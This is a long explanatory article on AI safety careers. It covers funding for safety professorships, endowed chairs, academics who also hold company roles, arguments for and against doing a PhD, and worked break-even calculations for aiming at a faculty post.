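Most funding for academic safety research goes to people who already have a place at a university. The Future of Life Institute funds doctoral students and postdocs directly through fellowships and offers professors money to take on others. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports David Krueger through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme (Schmidt Sciences, *David Krueger*). Grants can strengthen an application for a faculty job, since committees look for candidates who can win them, and can help an assistant professor get tenure. But they don't create permanent jobs, because somebody has to pay the salary after the grant ends.

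In October 2026, Nvidia made the largest recent pledge, promising British AI safety researchers $250 million over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company is giving computing capacity rather than money. Researchers at Oxford, Imperial College and University College London will be able to run larger experiments, but their universities cannot use the pledge to pay lecturers.

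New York's centre also relies mainly on existing staff. Its 80 researchers will stay at their home institutions and use the state's shared supercomputer. Binghamton University received a $30 million gift for the centre, in addition to another $25 million, according to the State University of New York (SUNY). If the university invested all $55 million and spent 4% of it a year, that $2.2 million would cover about nine professors at $250,000 each in salary and benefits. The centre may later hire its own faculty. It is still choosing its leaders, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, is only its interim co-director, according to Keswani (2026), in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*.

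A donor can create a permanent post by endowing a chair, which means giving a university money to invest so that the income supports a professor. At the same 4% spending rate and $250,000 annual cost, a chair needs an endowment of $6.25 million. Two of three recent gifts for chairs in AI exceeded that amount. The Hoya's *A $13.7 million gift creates endowed chair in computer science* reports on a new post at Georgetown, and BetaKit's *University of Toronto establishes AI research chair* describes a C$20 million chair named after Geoffrey Hinton, funded half by Google and half by the university. For the third chair, UC Irvine (2025) received $2 million from the software company SAP.

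| Chair | Funding | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | $13.7 million | $548,000 |
| Toronto | C$20 million | C$800,000 |
| UC Irvine | $2 million | $80,000 |

(The Toronto figure is an upper limit, because some of the money is for research rather than the endowment.)

The first two gifts could pay for an additional professor. Irvine's would cover less than a third of the cost, so it probably supports someone whose salary the university already pays. None of the three chairs is specifically for AI safety, although Georgetown links its post to technology and ethics. Chairs also tend to go to established researchers rather than new graduates.

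York's arrangement suits junior researchers better and needs much less money. The Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation is supporting the initial fellowship, and the department presumably then takes over the salary, which starts at between £45,413 and £55,755. The gift helped create a permanent post by paying for the early years, but only because the university had already committed to the lectureship. Tufts Now's *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery* (2026) describes another way to multiply a donation. Tufts hopes the gift will inspire others so that it can hire five professors across four schools, including its school of international affairs.

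Gifts for AI in general are far bigger than gifts for AI safety. The University of Southern California received $200 million in May 2026, partly to recruit AI researchers in areas such as new medicines, cybersecurity and creativity, according to Observer's *The Tech Billionaires Funding A.I.'s Next Chapter on Campus* (2026). A safety researcher may therefore have a better chance of getting a post funded by general AI gifts than one funded by safety gifts, if their work also fits a field the university wants.

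### Professors with a second job

Some safety academics leave for companies, and others combine a professorship with an outside role. Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anca Dragan of Berkeley, who are on both lists, took safety research jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind respectively. Krueger is both a professor in Montreal and chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform the public about AI risk, according to Manifund's *David Krueger*. Yoshua Bengio, also at Montreal, started the nonprofit LawZero.

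Some outside roles are much smaller than that. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The trust can appoint a majority of the company's board. Stubbs remains on the Harvard faculty and previously helped Harvard staff get access to AI models, including Anthropic's. Casper, by contrast, has promised never to work for a big technology company.

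These cases make the counts less reliable, since lists still show a professor on leave at a company as an academic. They also create fewer vacancies than they seem to, because a university often holds a post open for somebody on leave, and a professor who runs a nonprofit part-time still occupies one. Students may therefore lose their adviser even though no job opens up for a new candidate.

Other researchers choose a company without first becoming professors. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers describes turning down every academic offer to join OpenAI. Zellers was not a safety researcher, but the reasons could apply to one. OpenAI seemed the best place for Zellers's work, and San Francisco suited both Zellers and their partner.

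### Casper's proposal

As a graduate student, Casper suggested that aspiring safety professors look for a university with plenty of money, talented people and strong mathematics but a weak computer science department, ideally one already spending heavily to improve. A new professor could arrive during a wave of hiring, become established as the department grew, and gain more influence than in an already famous department. Casper still thought MIT, Berkeley and Stanford were excellent choices for extremely accomplished candidates.

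To find such places, Casper used one website's world rankings to plot universities' computer science rank against their overall rank and against their mathematics rank. A university ranked 15th overall and 50th in computer science, for example, would stand out as underperforming in computer science. Casper warned that the rankings were crude and that some kinds of computer science and mathematics matter more to safety than others. Several readers preferred rankings specific to computer science, but one of those counts papers without weighing their influence, and one reader thought it put the wrong universities at the top.

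The most basic objection was that few candidates can be so selective. The Berkeley student quoted earlier thought the chances were low for most people even at departments in the top 25, which fits the 13% estimate for graduates of leading programmes. Another reader pointed out that few candidates have several offers from top universities, and even fewer have offers so evenly matched that caring about safety would change their choice. This reader thought the idea was more useful for people choosing a doctoral programme, because they more often have several good offers.

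Critics also expected professors at weaker departments to struggle to recruit good graduate students. One former Yale undergraduate thought that few top graduate applicants wanted to come and that the undergraduates were often better researchers than the graduate students. A rich university attracts talented undergraduates even if its computer science department is weak, and they can work as research assistants. But the best of them leave for doctorates at higher-ranked departments.

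A safety professor may have less trouble attracting students than other professors do, because some students choose an adviser by research subject. One reader had heard that most of Krueger's lab at Cambridge had gone there to work on safety with him. If that is typical, the local students matter less than Casper assumed. It would also weaken the case for working at a university full of talented people who have never thought about safety, since most of a professor's value would come from training students who were already interested.

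Casper replied that being the first safety professor in a department could be better than being the fifth. At Yale, a first safety professor might receive many invitations, face little competition for students and speak up for the subject where nobody else would. The former undergraduate agreed about the competition but doubted that Yale's department would improve quickly, despite the university's wealth. Strong departments attract good faculty, who attract students and grants, which attract more good faculty, and a university cannot easily start that cycle by spending money.

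Rice plans to recruit 75 faculty for an interdisciplinary AI initiative, according to Newsroom America's *Rice University Launches Universitywide AI Initiative With 75 Faculty Hires* (2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison says it is adding 50 faculty posts with its new College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence, many of them likely to be joint appointments with other parts of the university. Casper had hiring waves like these in mind, though Wisconsin already has a professor on both safety lists.

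Safety researchers may get few of these jobs. The two lists have 72 names in the United States and Canada, equal to about 1.5% of the 4,791 computing professors in the Taulbee Survey. If the same share of Rice's 75 hires worked on safety, that would be about one person. A candidate may be able to improve those odds by talking to departments before they advertise. At Washington University in St. Louis, for instance, departments propose the AI posts they want, according to WashU's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire*.

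In other replies, readers suggested looking beyond computer science. Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and Victor Veitch at Chicago both have posts in statistics, which offers machine-learning researchers with a strong mathematical background another route to a professorship. One reader also reversed Casper's method, recommending that doctoral students in other subjects consider universities where computer science is unusually strong. Another favoured universities in capital cities, where a professor could advise governments. The same reader suggested that a postdoc at a top-five university might be worth more than a tenured post at one in the top 100 because safety researchers had plenty of funding at the time, though this comparison depends on the funding lasting.

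## What the odds mean for choosing an AI safety career

Poor odds of becoming a professor are a weak reason to avoid a doctorate, because graduates who never get a faculty post can still do safety research at companies, non-profits and government institutes. They are a better reason not to spend years preparing for a faculty job search. Starting a doctorate, planning it around becoming a professor and applying for faculty posts at the end are separate decisions, and a 30% chance of success can be enough to justify one but not another.

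If the chance of a professorship fell from 30% to 15% for students at leading programmes who want one, only 15 in 100 of them would end up in a different kind of job than before. If the research jobs they took instead were nearly as good, the doctorate would be worth almost as much as before.

The odds matter more to a student deciding whether to aim for a professorship than to one deciding whether to apply. Aiming for a professorship affects which papers the student writes and whether they do a postdoc, and they can't get that time back if no department hires them. Applying takes much less time. Someone close to finishing needs perhaps three months for statements, letters and interviews, and can apply to companies at the same time, so even a small chance may be worth taking.

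### How a professorship compares with other research jobs

Pay is the easiest difference to measure. New assistant professors in the United States earned a median of $128,000 for nine months' work in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. A professor with grant money for two summer months would earn about $156,000. Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 for a safety research job in San Francisco in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026). METR, a non-profit, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 in *Member of Technical Staff, Research*.

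Few graduates get jobs like these. Employers expected to pay new computer science PhDs an average of $121,667 in 2026, according to *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026). That is less than a new assistant professor earns in nine months. Someone whom Anthropic or METR would hire would therefore give up a lot of money by becoming a professor, but an average graduate might give up nothing.

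The other differences are harder to price:

| | Professorship | Company safety team | Non-profit or government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 13 or 14 doctoral students over a 30-year career | Junior colleagues and interns | Junior colleagues and fellows |
| Choice of research | Wide, but grants limit it | Managers often decide | The organisation often decides |
| Choice to publish | The professor's | The company's | The organisation's, within any confidentiality agreements |
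| Computing power | Usually the least | The most | Usually in between |
| Access to the strongest models | Mostly the public versions | Unreleased models, including their inner workings | Some early access, if companies agree |
| Time before leading research | 5 to 9 years from the start of the doctorate | No fixed time | No fixed time |

The last row makes the academic path look slower than it is, because many doctoral students choose their own projects well before they graduate. A new company researcher can work on important problems from the first month, but usually on somebody else's project. Anthropic says in a London job listing that its staff work as a single team on just a few large research efforts. That suits a researcher who agrees with the company's priorities, but someone with a different idea may find it easier to recruit two doctoral students than to persuade a company to change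 direction.

Professors' lack of computing power matters less for interpretability, benchmarks and theory, which need less computing power than training a leading model does. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former doctoral student describes regularly dropping ideas that seemed to need too much, but still calls the problem medium-sized. Academics can test an idea on a small model and hope that a company tries it on a large one. Lack of access to companies' unreleased models is harder to work around, because professors can't study a dangerous behaviour that appears only in those models.

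### The case for a doctorate

80,000 Hours says that someone who could get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD program would be on track to become a research lead. It thinks research leads are probably more valuable, generally, than people who carry out others' projects, and the vast majority of research leads have PhDs.

Adam Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* explains how an adviser could speed up a student's training. Testing an idea may take six months, but an experienced adviser can often tell at once whether it is promising, and why. Over five years, a student who learned only from finished projects would get about ten lessons, while one who discussed a new idea with an adviser every week would get more than 200. The adviser will sometimes be wrong, but students also learn by working out why they disagree.

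A doctorate also provides three to five years of funding, which Gleave thinks is long enough to try two or more ambitious research agendas. Independent researchers are just as free to try such agendas but usually lack a mentor. Gleave believes most people need at least an hour of mentoring every two weeks.

The number of research leads with doctorates doesn't prove that doctoral training made them leaders. *What’s the causal effect of a PhD* points out that some employers have required the degree, and that what students learn depends on their mentor's judgement and availability. People with the talent to lead research may also be more likely to start doctorates.

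Some people do lead research without a doctorate. Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) includes a count of ten people without doctorates who were leading research in April 2022 and clearly deserved funding. It adds that several might have done much better work five years later if they had taken a doctorate first. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* reports that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Nobody seems to have counted how many people tried to become research leads by each route, so we can't compare success rates.

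The evidence for doing a doctorate with a good mentor is much stronger than the evidence for doctorates in general. Gleave favours doctorates, but expects an engineering job at a top safety non-profit to be better than a doctorate at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

### The case for joining a laboratory without one

Anthropic's London listing, which offers £250,000 to £270,000, asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and says candidates need no formal credentials. Employers look for evidence of skill instead. According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team has said it would probably interview a like-minded candidate who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, within a few weeks.

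*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that people inside a company also choose better problems. They hear about safety failures as they happen, know what evidence would convince the people in charge, and can deploy a solution themselves. An academic may spend a year on a paper that no developer uses. The author left a doctorate in Germany and is less sure the argument applies elsewhere. A student in Berkeley who talks to company researchers every week would more easily learn what they need.

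Someone who joins a lab as an engineer can move into leadership later, and 80,000 Hours notes that the two roles have become less distinct at some large companies. But an engineer usually has less time for their own ideas than a PhD student does. Gleave warns that non-profits often have fixed agendas and junior staff who may not be able to mentor well. So the best time to practise choosing research questions may be before taking one of these jobs.

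The two paths also differ in whom the newcomer displaces. A safety-minded doctoral student may take a place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety. A safety organisation that rejected the same person would probably hire another safety researcher. If that researcher were 90% as good, the organisation would gain only 10% of a researcher's work by hiring the first person instead.

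This argument is weaker if employers can't fill their vacancies. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez says many safety organisations can't find enough of the right people to grow as fast as they need. The job market can still be very competitive if employers consider few applicants ready. A person who barely meets an employer's standard then adds little by taking the job, while a person well above it adds a lot.

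### Bengio's call to leave the companies

Bengio argues that safety work at the leading companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the companies' claim that they must build the most powerful systems before a less responsible rival does. He says no company or country is ready to build them safely.

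The letter draws on Bengio's experience of playing down colleagues' warnings for years, which he now attributes to wanting to continue the work. Company researchers may misjudge their reasons for staying if they too want to believe their work is safe. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, thinks the problem affects every leading company because competition pushes them all to spend too little on safety.

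The case for staying is that some work can be done only from inside. A company researcher can examine a model before its release and object if the tests are inadequate. Rodriguez reports that Claire Zabel, of the funder Coefficient Giving, counts influencing AI companies, as an employee or from outside, among the three most useful things people can do if little time remains. (Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders.) Zabel thinks how employees speak up may matter more than anything else they do at the company. Someone who would never object, or whom managers would ignore, has a weaker reason to stay.

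A student who agrees with Bengio has fewer acceptable alternatives to a professorship, so pursuing one despite the long odds is easier to justify. But independent employers are growing. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. If each researcher cost, say, $500,000 a year, including computing, that would support 100 people for four years. At their present rate, universities in the United States and Canada would need roughly 8 to 25 years to appoint 100 safety professors.

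### The case against a long path

If powerful AI arrives within a few years, a doctoral student may graduate too late to do much about it. Rodriguez asks people who believe that superintelligence could be a year or two away to apply for safety jobs before Christmas. Zabel calculates that if only a year remains and changing careers takes three months, nine useful months are left, and waiting another month uses up more than a tenth of them.

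In its older advice, 80,000 Hours said that such forecasts should not much affect the decision to do a doctorate. At the time it thought transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s, so it assumed more time than Rodriguez does. It argued that people's fit for particular jobs varies so much that a good fit can outweigh several years' delay. It also said that students can do useful research during a doctorate and leave if the forecasts change.

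How much that research is worth makes a large difference. Suppose that one person takes a safety job now and produces one unit of useful work a year. Another takes a five-year doctorate, produces *a* units a year during it and *v* units a year afterwards. If human safety research stops being useful after *T* years, the two produce the same total when:

5a + v(T − 5) = T

Solving for *T* gives the number of years the doctorate needs to catch up:

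| Yearly value of the student's research | Twice as productive after graduating | Three times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 7.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | Never behind | Never behind |

The threefold improvement comes from a reader who replied to *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* and considered it plausible because a few researchers are far more productive than the rest. The table overstates the benefit of the doctorate because it leaves out any improvement by the person who took the job. If five years of work experience also doubled that person's output, a student who had produced half as much during the doctorate would never catch up.

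A PhD can be the better choice even when the median forecast is short, because the date is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that useful work ends in 3 years or in 15. The person with a job expects to produce 9 units (half of 3 plus half of 15). A student with *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 2 expects to produce 12 (half of 1.5 plus half of 22.5).

But work may be more valuable if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have had time to contribute. In this example, each unit of work would have to be worth five times as much in the short scenario for the immediate job to be equally valuable. The disagreement therefore depends partly on the forecast and partly on how much one extra researcher could achieve in the next three years.

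The option to leave for a job helps a student less than it first appears. Financial Express' *‘Law and Med school is no longer safe’* quotes a department chair at Chicago whose student, with no professional experience, dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. But a student who leaves because an AI system can already do their research won't recover the lost time.

These arguments apply most to people who have not yet started a PhD. Someone who applies this December must wait nearly a year to begin, while a current doctoral student can switch to a safety project next month. For that student, a long postdoc or several years of unrelated papers would delay safety work more than the doctorate itself.

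### What a failed attempt costs

The financial cost comes mostly from the postdoc. New postdocs in the Computing Research Association's survey earned a median of $63,004 for nine months, equivalent to about $84,000 a year. Over two years, they would earn about $332,000 less than the bottom of METR's salary range and $532,000 less than the bottom of Anthropic's. The gap is about $75,000 when compared with the average starting salary for a computer science PhD.

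A student who wants to become a professor may pick a question with a standard benchmark over a more important one that might produce no result, because hiring committees want a clear record in an established field. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* warns students about these academic incentives and advises them to build a personal research agenda around important problems.

Some research topics suit both an academic career and AI safety. 80,000 Hours considers much academic work useful for safety even when nobody labels it that way, including research on hidden "backdoors" in models and on inputs designed to fool them. A student in one of these areas might give up very little to please a committee.

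Most of what the student builds up remains useful if no department hires them. Companies and non-profits also value good papers, a doctorate, strong references and experience running a project, and the research done during a postdoc is useful in itself. Teaching statements and papers on topics the student never cared about are less useful, and the student can't recover the time spent on them.

### A worked decision

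A second-year student at one of the four leading programmes who wants to work on AI safety has an estimated 30% chance of getting a research-university post within five years. The student must decide whether to aim for such a post or prepare for a research job at a company or non-profit.

The student makes these judgements about value, measured in years of work in such a job:

- Safety research will remain useful for ten years after graduation.
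- A year as a professor is worth 1.5, because the student cares a lot about independence and training others.
- A year as a postdoc is worth 0.75, and the postdoc lasts two years.
- Writing papers for hiring committees during the doctorate loses 0.5 in total.

Going straight to a research job is worth 10. If the student aims for a faculty post and gets one, the result is two years as a postdoc and eight as a professor, less the cost of the papers:

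2 × 0.75 + 8 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 13

If the attempt fails and the student takes a research job after the postdoc, the result is:

2 × 0.75 + 8 × 1 − 0.5 = 9

Aiming for a faculty post pays if the chance of success, *p*, is high enough to make the average at least 10:

13p + 9(1 − p) = 10

p = 0.25

The break-even chance is 25%, so aiming for a professorship is slightly better at odds of 30%. The expected total is 10.2, about ten weeks of work more than the alternative. In the middle case for the early 2030s, the odds are 21%, and aiming for a professorship yields about eight weeks less than the alternative. A student with these values has little reason to agonise over the choice, since neither option is much better.

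Other values could change the answer a lot. If the student expects safety research to remain useful for five years after graduation instead of ten, the postdoc leaves only three years as a professor. Success is then worth 5.5, failure 4 and a research job 5. The break-even chance rises to 67%, far above any reasonable estimate of the odds.

The next table includes that change and three others. Each row alters one assumption and leaves the rest as they were:

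| Changed assumption | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Research remains useful for 5 years instead of 10 | 67% |
| A year as a professor is worth 1.25 instead of 1.5 | 50% |
| Papers for hiring committees are equally useful for safety | 13% |
| The research job is worth 0.75 a year instead of 1 | 8% |

The last row could describe a student whom Bengio has persuaded. If that student values company work half as much as non-profit work and is equally likely to end up in either, the average alternative is worth 0.75. A professorship is then worth pursuing even with a much lower chance of getting one.

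The student can try just part of the plan by applying for faculty posts in the final year, without changing any papers or planning a postdoc. Applying might take three months, worth at most 0.25. Success would bring ten years as a professor, a gain of 5 over a research job, so applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5%.

The chance of going directly to a faculty post is probably a little higher than that. In 2025, departments reported the previous positions of 144 newcomers, 37 of whom (26%) came straight from the doctorate. Applying that share to the 30% estimate gives about 8%. A student who would never do a postdoc may therefore still have good reason to apply once.

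If that application fails, the student can decide about the postdoc separately. Out of 100 students who want a faculty post, about 8 would have gone straight into one, and another 22 would get one later:

22 / (100 − 8) = 0.24

By then the papers are finished, so the only remaining loss is the 0.5 from spending two years as a postdoc. The possible gain is 4 (eight years at an extra 0.5), so the break-even chance is 13%. The average unsuccessful applicant has a 24% chance the next time, so on these values trying again is worthwhile. But the chance is lower for someone who had no interviews and higher for someone who nearly got an offer.

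### Checkpoints

The dates below are for a student who takes five or six years to finish a doctorate and first applies for faculty posts in the autumn of the final year.

| Checkpoint | Started autumn 2025 | Starting autumn 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Already past | December 2026 to April 2027 |
| Third year | 2027–28 | 2029–30 |
| Year before applying | 2028–29 or 2029–30 | 2030–31 or 2031–32 |

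**Admission.** *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends that even people who would prefer a job apply, since they may not find one quickly. Someone who misses this December's deadlines usually cannot start until autumn 2028. Applying doesn't commit them to enrolling, and they can look for jobs while they wait for a reply.

The adviser is the most important factor in choosing between PhD offers. Gleave suggests asking how good the adviser is as a researcher and as a mentor, how interested they are in safety, and how freely their students choose projects. Current and former students can answer most of these questions. An adviser who needs someone for a specific grant may not be able to offer the freedom that makes a PhD attractive. A job is the better choice if it offers better mentoring and more relevant work than any of the PhD offers.

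An applicant with no good offers may need more research experience. Rogers-Smith suggests that a decent chance at a top-20 programme requires roughly one first-author workshop paper and one conference paper as about third author. A year or two as a research assistant could provide both. An applicant who enjoys engineering more than choosing research questions has good reason not to reapply.

Gleave advises students to work mainly on their own ideas after the first year or two. By the spring of the third year, a student should therefore have taken at least one of their own ideas to a clear result, even a negative one. If every project came from the adviser and the student prefers that, a research job on a strong team would probably suit them better than a professorship. If the adviser blocked the student's ideas, changing advisers could help more than leaving research.

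The student should also ask whether anyone outside the department has used their work. A company adopting a test, or a non-profit building on a method, is better evidence of the work's value for safety than a conference acceptance. Continued unhappiness is also a reason to leave. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes how its author, before starting, promised to review the decision later and found that the promise made leaving easier.

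A student who starts next autumn will also know by 2029–30 whether the shortest automation forecasts were right. If AI systems can by then choose a good question, run the experiments and check the answer without the student, it will be hard to justify expecting ten more useful years. The break-even chance would then move towards 67%, and the student should drop the faculty plan even if their record is excellent.

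In the year before applying, the student can replace the 30% average with evidence about their own prospects. They should ask three potential referees whether they could write a strong letter, and find out how many interviews recent graduates with similar records got. They should also count the faculty jobs advertised in their research area that autumn. If a referee hesitates, the student still has time to finish another project or find someone who knows their work better. If departments have advertised almost no jobs in the area, the student should spend the year preparing for other research jobs and treat a faculty job as unlikely.

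A student with a good outside offer may have to decide earlier, but can ask the employer to delay the start date until faculty interviews finish in the spring. If the employer refuses, the student should weigh the offer against their chance of a faculty post and the years they would accept as a postdoc to get it. After the search, someone with several interviews but no offer has a reasonable case for a postdoc. Someone with no interviews should take the research job unless they can name a specific paper or change in the market that would improve their chances in the next search.
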